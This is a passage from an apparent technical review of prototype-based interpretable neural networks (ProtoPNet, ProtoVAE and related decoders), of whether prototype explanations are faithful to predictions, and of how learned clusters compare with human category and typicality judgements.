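Suppose someone shifts every prototype in that version by the same vector $\mathbf{v}$, at right angles to the flat sheet through the prototypes. For any input, the squared distances to all the prototypes change by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. But the decoder now receives different codes, and if the direction of $\mathbf{v}$ encodes stroke thickness, it draws all the prototypes as bold digits. Someone who saw these pictures might wrongly think that bold strokes affect the network's answer.

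In the 2018 network, which learns $W$, such a shift can change the probabilities. But people can't tell from a picture alone which of its features the classifier uses, which limits how well the picture can explain a decision.

### Showing a training patch instead

Three of the 2018 network's designers soon stopped using a decoder. In *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of the 2019 ProtoPNet paper, they write that the earlier network fails to produce realistic prototype images when trained on natural photographs. ProtoPNet shows pieces of real photographs instead.

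Its encoder turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 vectors, each of which describes the photograph around one position. A prototype is a single vector of the same length. The network compares the prototype with all 49 vectors $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$ and keeps the best match:

$$s_j = \max_{\tilde{\mathbf{z}}} \log\left(\frac{\|\tilde{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{p}_j\|^2 + 1}{\|\tilde{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{p}_j\|^2 + \epsilon}\right)$$

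The logarithm turns small distances into high similarity scores, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The network keeps only the highest score for each prototype, a step called max-pooling, so a bird's head counts equally wherever it appears. One photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. A final layer weights the scores and adds them up for each species. Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes for each of 200 species.

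During training, "This Looks Like That" periodically replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from any training photograph of the same class. The paper proves that this doesn't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the prediction was confident enough. To display a prototype, it takes the photograph the vector came from and computes the prototype's similarity to the vector at each of the 49 positions. It enlarges this 7 by 7 map into a heatmap the size of the photograph, then crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of the heatmap's pixels.

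The result is a real example whose code matches the prototype exactly. A decoded prototype may not match exactly, since the encoder might give the decoder's picture a somewhat different code. But the exact match is between vectors, and the crop is only a guess at which pixels produced the matching vector. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) objects that the enlarged map assumes the encoder preserves the positions of things in the image. Carmichael and colleagues point out that each vector in ProtoPNet can depend on the entire photograph, so it is wrong to attribute a prototype to a few pixels. The crop also contains whatever else was there, such as a branch behind the bird's head, and doesn't show whether the branch matters.

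Real examples can also be repetitive, so using them doesn't guarantee a useful selection. Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on QuickDraw sketches, using a small encoder. Only two training sketches represented the ten lion prototypes, five each, and one of those sketches was uninformative. For a test sketch of an apple, the three most similar prototypes were all lions. However, this was a rival team's version of ProtoPNet, trained on data it wasn't designed for.

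A generated image has roughly the opposite strengths. It shows the whole input, and designers can draw a prototype without moving it to a training example. It can also summarise what a group of images has in common, though the result may be a blend that never occurs. Not displaying an actual case can be an advantage in hospitals, where patients' scans may be confidential. When the training data are available, people can look at both generated images and real ones. Gautam and colleagues put decoded prototypes beside their three nearest training images, which made it clear, for instance, that one blurry dog stood for white dogs on a dark background.

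### ProtoVAE and the problem of stray prototypes

Gautam and colleagues kept the decoder and tried to make it more reliable near the codes. ProtoVAE's encoder turns each image into a Gaussian distribution over possible codes, and the decoder has to reconstruct the image from a code drawn at random from that distribution. Because the draw changes each time, the decoder learns to produce sensible pictures from all the nearby codes, including places where a prototype might lie.

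The classifier compares the same random point with the prototypes, using ProtoPNet's similarity formula, and feeds the scores into a linear layer. Each class has 5 or 10 prototypes, depending on the dataset. The loss has three parts. The first penalises wrong classifications. The second pushes the prototypes of a class in different directions from their common centre so that they don't all become the same. The third combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for clouds that lie far from the prototypes of their own class. This penalty gives the most weight to the prototypes an image already resembles.

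The decoded prototypes show variation within a class, such as 2s with flat or rounded bases and sandals with heels or flat soles. The pictures are somewhat blurred, and more so on CIFAR-10, where images in the same class differ more. Gautam and colleagues regard the blur as a sign that a prototype represents the true mean of a subset of its class, and say that using more prototypes reduces it. They accept that their explanations "can only be as good as the decoder".

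Decoded prototypes can be unrecognisable as well as blurry. Blanchard and colleagues trained ProtoVAE to separate odd from even digits, using 20 prototypes and varying how often each digit occurred. Most of the prototypes decoded to abstract shapes instead of digits. A few prototypes were the nearest ones for almost all of the images, and the rest lay in regions unlike any of the data. This resembles the car experiment without $R_1$. ProtoVAE's loss pulls images towards prototypes they already resemble, but has no term that requires every prototype to have an image nearby.

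In their own network, ProtoGMVAE, the prototypes are the centres of a mixture of Gaussians that has to fit the distribution of all the codes. On the odd and even digits, its prototypes included every digit from 0 to 9. On clothing, it used only 6 of its 100 prototypes for trousers, which look much alike, leaving more for varied classes such as dresses.

Blanchard and colleagues also measured the mean squared difference in pixels between an input and the picture of its closest prototype. ProtoGMVAE reduced this error from ProtoVAE's 0.0086 to 0.0041 on digits and from 0.0076 to 0.0023 on clothing, but only from 0.0031 to 0.0027 on house numbers. Its pictures therefore look more like the data, but they don't necessarily explain the classification better. The class depends only on the cluster probabilities, while the decoder uses a separate latent space. The designers separated the two because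 images that look alike sometimes belong to different classes.

### Other recent decoders

*ProtoVAE* adds up evidence from many prototypes, so no single picture corresponds to its answer. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses only the distance to the nearest prototype of each class, so one picture per class shows every prototype whose distance enters the decision.

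Averaging remains common in newer designs. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026), the prototypes stand for parts of images, and the decoder turns each one into the mean of a Gaussian distribution over pixels with a fixed variance. Maximizing the likelihood under such a Gaussian is equivalent to minimizing the squared error, so the best picture for a prototype is again the average of the parts assigned to it.

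An average is also sensitive to outliers, because squared error gives distant points a strong pull. Xu, Xing and Wang (2026), in *Pro-t-VaDE*, address this in a model that sorts unlabelled images into clusters and decodes the cluster centres. They replace the Gaussians with Student's t distributions, which allow for more extreme values. In effect, each image's pull on a centre is multiplied by

$$\frac{\nu + d}{\nu + \Delta^2}$$

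where $d$ is the number of latent dimensions, $\Delta$ is the image's distance from the centre relative to the spread of the cluster, and $\nu$ is a number that the model learns for each cluster. With $d = 10$ and $\nu = 5$, a typical image with $\Delta^2 = 10$ has a weight of 1. A corrupted one with $\Delta^2 = 100$ has a weight of 0.14. It lies about three times as far away but pulls less than half as hard. Xu and colleagues report that their decoded centres kept the distinctive features of each class when they added noise to the images, while those of other generative methods often collapsed into similar blurs.

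A decoder can also produce something other than a picture. *ProtoX-AD* (2026) looks for anomalies in time series, such as sensor readings, and its decoder turns each prototype into a curve that people can compare with a new recording.

A large image generator can produce much sharper pictures than any of these decoders. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses one, FLUX.1-schnell, to illustrate an ordinary classifier without retraining it. It first recombines the classifier's internal channels so that each responds, as far as possible, to one visual feature. Then it adjusts the generator's text input until the images strongly activate one channel and few others. The method needs no training data and can generate many different images for each channel, which gives people a better idea of the shared feature than a single picture would.

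But the generator supplies most of the detail. It learned from other data what fur and feathers look like, and will draw them crisply even if the classifier responds only to a patch of brown. Li and colleagues had raised the same objection to activation maximisation. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the method may find no valid picture of a feature the generator has never learned to draw, so specialised fields would need their own generators.

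## Does a prototype explain the prediction?

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* describes its explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes". This is true of the last step, which anyone can repeat using the digit network's 15 distances and its weights.

But few people will read 15 distances and 150 weights. They will look at the one or two closest prototypes, see a 6, and conclude that the network chose 6 because the image resembles that 6. This is only right if the nearest prototypes are enough to determine the class, which doesn't follow from the promise. The distances also don't show which part of the image produced them. If a smudge near the edge of an image moved its code towards the 0 prototype, the network would correctly compute a shorter distance to the 0, but nobody could tell from that distance that the smudge was the cause.

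### When the nearest prototype loses

Suppose a network has two classes and two prototypes, one that looks like an A and one that looks like a B. An image's code lies at a squared distance of 1 from the A prototype and 0.5 from the B prototype. The network has learned a weight of −1 between the A prototype and its class, a weight of −5 between the B prototype and its class, and weights of 0 elsewhere. The scores are −1 for class A and −2.5 for class B, so the network picks A with a probability of 82%. Someone who saw only the nearest prototype would have expected B.

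The published weights for the digits differ by almost as much. The 0 prototype has a weight of −25.66 for its own class, while one of the 2s has only −8.78. If an image is at a distance of 0.3 from the 0 and 0.6 from that 2, class 2 scores higher on these two distances alone (−5.3 against −6.8), although the image is twice as close to the 0. The other 13 distances could reverse this, so nobody can tell the predicted class from the nearest prototype alone.

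Some of the evidence for a prediction also comes from how little the image resembles a prototype. The weights from the 8 prototype are 7.77 for class 1 and −2.34 for class 9, so each extra unit of distance from the 8 favours 1 over 9 by 10.1 points. A picture of the nearest prototype can't show this kind of evidence.

For 14 of the 15 prototypes, the most negative weight belongs to the digit the picture resembles. The exception looks like a 2 but has weights of −4.82 for 7, −4.14 for 8 and only −2.69 for 2. Being close to this prototype therefore raises the scores for 7 and 8 more than the score for 2. Li and colleagues noticed this and suggest that the three classes share the prototype. They point out that hiding the digit's tail makes it look like a 7, and joining its upper-left end to its lower-right end makes it look like an 8. They may be right, but they inferred this from the picture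 after training, which makes it the kind of post-hoc explanation they had objected to, and they report no test of it.

They also say the clustering term $R_2$ keeps explanations faithful, because it makes the network use nearby prototypes. But $R_2$ does not constrain the weights, and the digit network relies heavily on distant prototypes to rule classes out.

Removing the learned weights, as Tucker and Shah did, solves the problem only if each class has a single prototype. If the nearest prototype belongs to class A, at a squared distance of 1, and two class B prototypes each lie at 1.2, the network predicts B, because the two B prototypes have a combined probability of 62%.

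### How many comparisons settle the class?

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, looked for explanations that guarantee the prediction. An abductive latent explanation is a set of comparisons with prototypes that is sufficient for the prediction, so every input that matches the set must get the same class. They worked with ProtoPNet, a part-prototype network that by default shows people a fixed number of the most similar prototypes.

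Their example is a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. The table gives the weights and the similarity scores for two photographs, where a higher score means a better match.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
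| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first photograph scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as a royal penguin. If the network shows only its best match, the explanation is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. The second photograph has the same best match with the same score of 8, but the network classifies it as an emperor, by 137 to 115. The network would therefore give the same explanation for two different classifications.

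To find a sufficient set, the simplest algorithm lists prototypes in order of similarity and checks after each one whether the list is long enough. Any prototype not yet on the list must have a similarity between 0 and the lowest value listed. For each rival class, the algorithm gives the unlisted prototypes whichever values in this range help the rival most. If $c$ is the predicted class and $a_j$ the similarity to prototype $j$, the list is sufficient when

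$$\max_{a} \sum_j (W_{kj} - W_{cj})\, a_j \le 0 \quad \text{for every rival class } k$$

If the list includes only the royal's beak, the other four similarities could be as high as 8, and emperor could win by 96 points. Adding the second-best match, the emperor's neck patch at 3, limits the remaining three to 3 or less. Even in its best case, emperor now loses 81 points to 95, so these two comparisons prove the answer. Although the neck patch is a feature of the wrong species, it belongs in the explanation because it shows how weak the best evidence for an emperor is.

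A second algorithm uses geometry. The distances between prototypes are fixed after training, so the distance from a code to one prototype limits its distance to all the others. If a code lies 1 from a prototype, and that prototype lies 5 from another, the triangle inequality puts the code between 4 and 6 from the other one. Knowing two distances narrows the range further, because the code must lie where two spheres intersect. With radii of 3 and 4 and centres 5 apart, the intersection fits inside a sphere of radius 2.4. The algorithm adds comparisons until the class is certain, then removes any it doesn't need.

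The same reasoning applies to whole-input prototypes. In the example with the A and the B, the unsquared distances are 1 and 0.71. Suppose the prototypes are 1.6 apart. The distance to the A alone then implies that the code is at least 0.6 from the B, so class B scores at most −1.8, below A's −1. That is enough to establish the prediction. Although the B is nearer, knowing only the distance to it is not enough, because the code could be as far as 2.31 from the A, and A's score could be as low as −5.3.

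Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class. The table shows how many of the most similar prototypes the first algorithm needed on average.

| Dataset | Prototypes | Needed when the prediction was right | Needed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
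| Oxford Pets | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CUB-200 birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

The geometric algorithm cut the CIFAR-10 figure for correct predictions to 6.6. The algorithm needed many more comparisons for photographs that the network divides into many patches, because it counts each pairing of a patch with a prototype separately. For misclassified photographs of birds, it needed all 98,000 comparisons. Soria and colleagues therefore suggest that a large set of comparisons could be a warning that a prediction is unreliable.

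Soria and colleagues conclude that "nearly all" of the original ProtoPNet explanations for these networks are misleading, because on average ten prototypes were enough only on the digits dataset. The averages don't quite support this. Correctly classified cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average, so ten may well have been enough for many of them. The first algorithm also has to allow for every combination of similarities within its limits, even those no photograph could produce, so it may require more comparisons than real images need. Still, as Soria and colleagues say, a person could not use a list of over 200 prototypes as an explanation.

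A simpler count supports them. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* treats a prototype as active if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest one for that image. In a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes, about 1,348 were active for an average bird photograph. But 99.3% of the final weights were close to zero, which leaves about 14 prototypes with a larger weight for each species. Most of the active prototypes therefore have little or no effect on the predicted species' score. They matter because they affect the scores of the other 199 species, and a proof has to show that each of those scores is lower.

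The size of the sets depends on the network's design. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) extended the method to networks that don't use Euclidean distance. The first algorithm works with any similarity score, but the geometric one needed new limits. For networks that compare directions, the paper applies the triangle inequality to angles. If a code lies 30° from one prototype, and that prototype lies 90° from a second, the code must lie between 60° and 120° from the second. PIP-Net, a part-prototype network, makes the similarities at each position add up to 1, so if two prototypes have similarities of 0.7 and 0.2 at a position, no other can exceed 0.1 there.

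On the bird photographs, PIP-Net needed 18 prototypes on average, though the number varied widely (standard deviation 38). A newly trained ProtoPNet needed 314 on average, and three other designs needed between 58 and 95. PIP-Net's final weights can't be negative and most of them are zero, which makes rival classes easier to rule out. The geometric algorithm was much slower than the simple list. For ProtoPNet, its sphere version took about 41 minutes per bird instead of one second, and for two of the other designs it did not finish within the time limit.

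These measurements all come from part-prototype networks. A whole-image network has only one code per input and often far fewer prototypes, so its sets could be much smaller. The digit network's sets can't have more than 15 members.

### Prototypes that show the same thing

A list of prototypes is also less informative if several of them represent the same feature. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a ProtoPNet class in which six of the ten prototypes respond to nearly the same pattern on a bird's wing. Researchers call this prototype collapse.

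Lin and Wright measure it with two scores between 0 and 1, using bird photographs with annotated body parts. Coverage is high when most prototypes match some part and most parts have a prototype. Diversity falls when prototypes for the same part highlight the same pixels, or when most prototypes match the same few parts. ProtoPNet scored 0.443 for coverage and 0.152 for diversity.

Their repair splits the encoder's output among ten attention heads, which combine information from across the image in different ways, and ties each of a species' ten prototypes to a different head. A further loss term pushes the heads' prototypes apart. This raised diversity to 0.277 and accuracy from 76.1% to 81.6%. Penalising prototypes that respond to the background then raised diversity to 0.427, with hardly any change in accuracy. More than half of the gain in diversity came from this last step, which requires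 a person or another program to mark where the bird is.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, blame the usual classification loss, cross-entropy. Late in training, it tends to pull the codes of each class towards their mean, an effect called neural collapse. If the codes for a bird's wing and head become the same, ten prototypes have only one thing to match. Jia and colleagues therefore require the prototypes of a class to be at right angles to each other, so that they can't coincide. They also let the network drop unneeded prototypes, and penalize diffuse or overlapping heatmaps.

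With a ResNet-50 encoder, their network classified 88.4% of the birds correctly, compared with 84.0% for ProtoPNet. Its consistency score, which measures how reliably a prototype picks out the same body part in different photographs, was 76.8, compared with ProtoPNet's 56.0. Without the right-angle rule, accuracy fell to 85.2% and consistency to 65.0, so the rule accounts for much of the improvement. But the rule applies only to the prototypes, so it can't by itself stop the codes from shrinking to a point, and two perpendicular prototypes can still respond to the same patch of wing. This is presumably why the overlap penalty helps.

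Carretero and colleagues avoid extra loss terms. They set their fixed prototypes at right angles to each other and, at each position in the image, apply a softmax across all the prototypes so that their responses sum to 1. If one responds strongly, the others can respond only weakly. This discourages prototypes from sharing a position but doesn't rule it out, since two could each have a response of 0.5.

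Whole-input prototypes can become redundant too, as the car network's did without $R_2$. But the mechanism that Jia and colleagues describe should be weaker in a network with a decoder, because the reconstruction loss, which ProtoPNet lacks, keeps the codes within a class from becoming identical. Some repetition is harmless in a whole-image network, as with the digit network's three 6s.

### Heatmaps that miss the relevant pixels

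The heatmaps of part-prototype networks can be wrong even when the similarity scores are correct. The vector for one position can depend on the whole photograph, so changing the background may alter the score for a "beak" prototype even though the heatmap marks only the beak.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* describes an automatic test of whether the heatmap captures everything relevant. The test draws a box around the highlighted region, adds faint noise to all the pixels outside it, and runs the network again. If the heatmap does capture everything relevant, the similarity score and the position of the best match should hardly change. The test is part of a set of 22 metrics. Others measure how much of the highlighted area lies outside the object, how far apart the prototypes are, and how many of them the network uses.

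*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) used some of these metrics to compare networks on the bird photographs. In ProtoPNet, about 26% of the area highlighted for the five best-matching prototypes lay outside the bird, compared with 62% in PIP-Net, the design with the short sufficient sets. A few comparisons may be enough to determine PIP-Net's answer, but many of those may be with grass or branches. The heatmaps may also be wrong, and this metric doesn't show which explanation is correct.

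ProtoMask limits which pixels can affect each vector. A separate program, SAM2, divides a photograph into regions, and the network crops the photograph to each region and encodes the crops one at a time. Pixels outside a crop can't affect its vector, so everything in the photograph that contributed to a match is inside the crop. People still need a heatmap to see which parts of the crop mattered.

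This certainty came with a much lower consistency score, 6% against 47% for ProtoPNet under the same training conditions, although ProtoMask classified more of the birds correctly (73.0% against 68.6%). SAM2 seldom divides two birds of the same species in the same way, so the network relied on the few regions that recur, such as the whole bird, and many of its prototypes were duplicates. Meinert and colleagues conclude that current segmentation programs are poorly suited to the task.

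The 2018 network compares whole images, so it needs no heatmap. It therefore can't mark the wrong pixels, but it also doesn't show which pixels made an image resemble a prototype.

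## Do the clusters follow human categories?

Showing people a picture of the nearest prototype is most useful if the network groups images roughly as they do. Psychologists' two main theories of how people form categories both resemble the arithmetic of a prototype case network.

### Robins and penguins

Older theories held that people categorise by definition, so that anything with the required features is a member and all members are equal. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that everyday categories seldom work like this. Besides judging a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin, people understand sentences about typical members faster, and are quicker to name the category when they see a picture of one, as Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024) explain in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*

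Rosch connected typicality with family resemblance. *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos, 2021) illustrates family resemblance with four items that have the features AB, BC, CD and DE. Each item shares a feature with at least one other, but no feature belongs to all four. Typical members share the most features with the rest. For example, a pigeon flies, has feathers and a beak, lays eggs and builds a nest, while a penguin has only some of these features.

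Researchers measure typicality by asking people to rate each member of a category, for example from 1 to 7, or by giving people 30 seconds to list as many members as they can and counting how many people name each one.

Vidal Pino and colleagues complain that prototype methods in machine learning don't account for typicality. Most of these methods use all the examples of a class, typical or not, and give each feature the same importance in every class. But a feature's importance can depend on the class. Weight, for example, determines whether something is light but is irrelevant to whether it is red. They therefore compute a class's centre from its typical members only, and multiply each feature's distance from the centre by the feature's importance for that class. The 2018 network measures distance in the same way for every class, and its clustering terms treat a badly written 6 like any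 other 6.

### Prototypes or stored examples?

Prototype models assume that people compare a new item with the centre of each category. Exemplar models assume that they compare it with all the members they remember. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models*, write the similarity of an item $\mathbf{y}$ to a category $C$ as

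$$S_{\text{prototype}} = e^{-d(\mathbf{y},\, \boldsymbol{\mu}_C)} \qquad S_{\text{exemplar}} = \sum_{\mathbf{x} \in C} e^{-\beta\, d(\mathbf{y},\, \mathbf{x})}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_C$ is the average of the members, $d$ is a squared distance that can give some dimensions more weight than others, and $\beta$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Both models then turn similarities into the probability that a person chooses category $i$:

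$$P(i) = \frac{S_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_k S_k^{\gamma}}$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes the choices more deterministic. If $\gamma$ is 1 and all dimensions count equally, the prototype model is the same as the simplest version of the network, which has one prototype per class, except that the network learns where to put its prototypes instead of averaging each class's examples.

The two models can classify the same item differently. Suppose items differ only in length, category A has members of length 0 and 6, and category B has members of length 3 and 4. The averages are 3 and 3.5. An item of length 6 is identical to a member of A, but it is closer to B's average, so the prototype model assigns it to B with 94% probability. With $\beta$ equal to 1, the exemplar model assigns it to A with 98% probability.

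Experimenters have used such disagreements by inventing categories and teaching them to volunteers. In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, for example, the prototypes of two categories share no features, and every other item belongs to the category whose prototype it resembles more. In such laboratory studies, exemplar models have usually fitted people's answers better than prototype models. With enough training, people can learn categories whose boundaries are too complicated to reproduce with a single centre per category.

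Exemplar models can also predict some findings that seem to favour prototypes. In recognition tests, for instance, people prefer the central item of a category even if they have never seen it. An exemplar model can predict this because the central item is similar to many remembered ones. The laboratory evidence is also narrow, since most of it comes from simple artificial items that vary in only a few ways.

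### Where the network stands

Prototype and exemplar models are the two ends of a scale. *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior* (Singh, Peterson and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of models with $K$ centres per category. A model with one centre is a prototype model, and one with as many centres as training examples is an exemplar model. The 2018 network seems to belong between them, much nearer the prototype end. It has three prototypes for about 5,500 training images of a 6, and $R_1$ pulls each prototype towards a real case.

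However, the way the network combines its distances makes it more like a pure prototype model. The models of Singh and colleagues turn each distance into a similarity and then add the similarities, so one close match is enough. The 2018 network adds the weighted distances directly. Suppose a class has two prototypes a distance of 2 apart, each with a weight of −1. A code that coincides with one of them has squared distances of 0 and 4, so it scores −4. A code halfway between them has squared distances of 1 and 1, so it scores higher, at −2, even if it looks like neither prototype. Adding similarities would instead give the exact match 1.02 and the halfway code 0.74.

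The same holds for any number of prototypes. Completing the square in the formula for the score gives

$$v_k = s_k \|\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{c}_k\|^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad \mathbf{c}_k = \frac{1}{s_k} \sum_j W_{kj}\,\mathbf{p}_j$$

provided that the row sum $s_k$ isn't zero. For the class 6, the published weights add up to about −7.4. The network therefore scores an image as a 6 by its squared distance from a single point, a weighted combination of all 15 prototypes, and nobody sees a picture of that point. The three 6s show people some of the variety in the class, but they don't give the classifier three separate ways to recognise a 6. Tucker and Shah's version without $W$ adds the probabilities of a class's prototypes, so it does lie between the two psychological models.

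### What the labels supply

The main evidence that the clusters match human categories comes from the digits. The codes gather around points that decode to recognisable digits, and where a digit has several prototypes, they differ in ways that people can describe. Li and colleagues note that the two 3s have different curvatures, and the three 6s differ in where the loop closes. The labels contain nothing about handwriting, so these differences must have been learned from the images. But people who recognise a difference when they see the prototypes might not use it to sort digits themselves, and Li and colleagues didn't ask anyone to sort the 6s.

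The division into ten digits comes from the labels, and changing the labels changes the clusters. In the car experiment, the labels were viewing angles, so two quite different cars seen from the same side belonged to the same class, while pictures of one car before and after a 15° turn belonged to different classes. People sorting the pictures without instructions would probably group them by car.

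Tucker and Shah gave a network two labels for each digit, its value and whether it was odd or even. In a two-dimensional latent space, the codes for each digit formed a cluster, with the even clusters on the right and the odd ones on the left. The clusters for 3 and 8 were in opposite halves even though the two digits look alike.

A match with people is independent evidence only if the labels couldn't have produced it. For example, a network might find the human categories before it receives any labels, or rank the members of a category as people do. It might also have low confidence on the same images that people are unsure about, or group its categories into larger ones that the labels don't specify. Researchers have looked for all of these, though mostly in relatives of the 2018 network or in ordinary networks. These tests also need an ordinary network with a similar encoder for comparison,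 because otherwise any match could come from the encoder rather than the prototypes.

### Clusters found without labels

Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024), in *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, trained variational autoencoders on images without labels. An ordinary variational autoencoder encourages all the codes to form one cloud around the origin. Theirs expects the codes to form $K$ clouds:

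$$p(\mathbf{z}) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} q(\mathbf{z} \mid \mathbf{u}_k)$$

Each $\mathbf{u}_k$ is a prototype image that starts as random pixels and changes during training. $q(\mathbf{z} \mid \mathbf{u}_k)$ is the distribution over codes that the encoder assigns to it.

On handwritten digits, the codes formed clusters that largely matched the ten digits, and the prototypes were in the middle of those clusters. To test this, Zhang and colleagues decoded each prototype, used a separately trained classifier to identify its digit, and gave each test image the label of its nearest prototype. The labels were 92.5% accurate with 500 prototypes and 86.6% accurate with 20. Accuracy fell to 68% with ten prototypes because they covered only eight of the digits.

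They also classified each test image by the labels of its nearest training images in the latent space. The table gives the percentage correct. The last column leaves out deer, cats, birds and aeroplanes, the categories people agree on least.

| Prototypes | Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 without four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 41.3 | 51.7 |
| 10 | 94.8 | 40.6 | 55.3 |
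| 20 | 97.8 | 41.1 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 97.3 | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| 500 | 98.1 | 41.6 | 55.5 |

On the full set of photographs, prototypes hardly helped. The codes formed tighter clusters than those of the ordinary autoencoder, but the clusters didn't follow human categories closely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network without labels may separate blue backgrounds from green ones instead of deer from horses.

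The advantage on digits also depends on how distinct the categories are. Zhang and colleagues blurred the boundaries by flipping pixels to make each image more like a different digit. At one fairly high noise level, the autoencoder without prototypes scored 80.3% and the one with 20 prototypes scored 68.1%.

Earlier experiments support this. Veen and colleagues placed prototypes in an unlabelled latent space, and these separated 0s from 1s although both had the same label. ProtoGMVAE found all ten digits from odd and even labels. But digits are an unusually favourable case. Unlike deer and horses, they are designed so that people can tell them apart, so a method that groups images by shape has a good chance of finding the categories.

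*Deep Taxonomic Networks for Unsupervised Hierarchical Prototype Discovery* (Wang, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that looks for categories at several levels by arranging the clouds in a binary tree. Each parent's centre is a weighted average of its two children's centres, and its spread is wide enough to include both children. Without labels, the network divided one group of hoofed animals in CIFAR-10 into deer-like animals and horses with riders. It also separated emergency vehicles from other cars. However, it also grouped images by colour and silhouette, and one cluster of cars included ostriches.

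For photographs, Wang and colleagues also train the encoder to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same image. This is meant to reduce the influence of accidental similarities, such as the blue sky in pictures of ships and birds. Although this training doesn't use labels, it still relies on human judgement, because the designers decide which alterations leave the subject unchanged.

### Typicality

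In an early study, *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate how typical new images were of eight ImageNet categories, and compared the ratings with the responses of three ordinary networks. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2021), in their review *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)*, describe the correlation with the final layer as very high. The correlation fell steadily in earlier layers, and the earliest showed none.

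The labels didn't include how typical each image was, so this match is better evidence than clustering by class. But the match was strongest in the layer closest to the labels. An odd-looking or badly framed dog may lower the network's score and seem atypical to people, even if the network and people have little else in common.

Filus and Domańska (2025), in *What is the doggest dog?*, extended the comparison to 42 networks trained on ImageNet. They looked for each network's most and least typical members of everyday categories such as birds and fish. Their published code contains three methods for this. One depends on a random starting point, so they ran it 500 times for each network and category. They conclude that the networks agree with each other to a significant degree, and largely with people. The networks all learned from the same labelled photographs, which makes their agreement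 with each other less surprising.

Vemuri and colleagues found a much weaker match. They took 27 categories for which 250 people had listed members in 30 seconds, and collected at least 20 pictures of each member. For each of 14 vision networks trained on ImageNet, they averaged the codes of each member's pictures, then averaged the results across members to get a prototype for the category. They ranked the members by closeness to this prototype and compared the ranking with people's. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The best vision network reached 0.146, and AlexNet, from 2012, reached 0.140.

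Language models, which represent the members' names instead of pictures, did better, at up to 0.429. Combining one language model with AlexNet gave 0.50. Part of this gain was guaranteed, because Vemuri and colleagues fitted the combination to the human data, and adding a second predictor can't make such a fit worse. Still, the gain suggests that pictures and words carry partly different information about typicality.

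The measure probably favoured language, because how many people name an item in 30 seconds depends on how familiar it is and how often they hear about it, which a photograph doesn't show. The networks could still have captured reasonably well which birds look most typical.

Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, used a purely visual task. In an existing dataset, 30 to 33 people had looked at five pictures from a category and picked the most typical and the least typical. Inbar and Golan kept 785 categories and tried to predict both choices by combining the codes of five large vision networks with three theories of categories: a prototype model, an exemplar model, and a linear boundary like the one in an ordinary classifier.

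Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. Predicting from the other participants' answers was right only 32.75% of the time, because people often disagree. The best of the 15 combinations, a prototype model using the codes of a network trained to classify ImageNet, was right 15.3% of the time, a little over a third of the way from chance to that ceiling. Its lead over the others wasn't consistently significant. In simulations, the 15 combinations made different predictions, so richer data could distinguish between them.

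The linear boundary was clearly the best at classifying the images, but not at predicting their typicality. It rates extreme examples as the most typical, because its confidence keeps growing with distance from the boundary. A prototype case network's probabilities can have the same fault. In the small example with prototypes at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), a code exactly on the first prototype has a 96.5% probability of belonging to the first class. A code at (−1, −1) is further from that prototype but gets 99.9%, because it is also further from the other two. An image's distance from the prototype, rather than its probability, therefore shows how typical it is for the network.

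### Images that people disagree about

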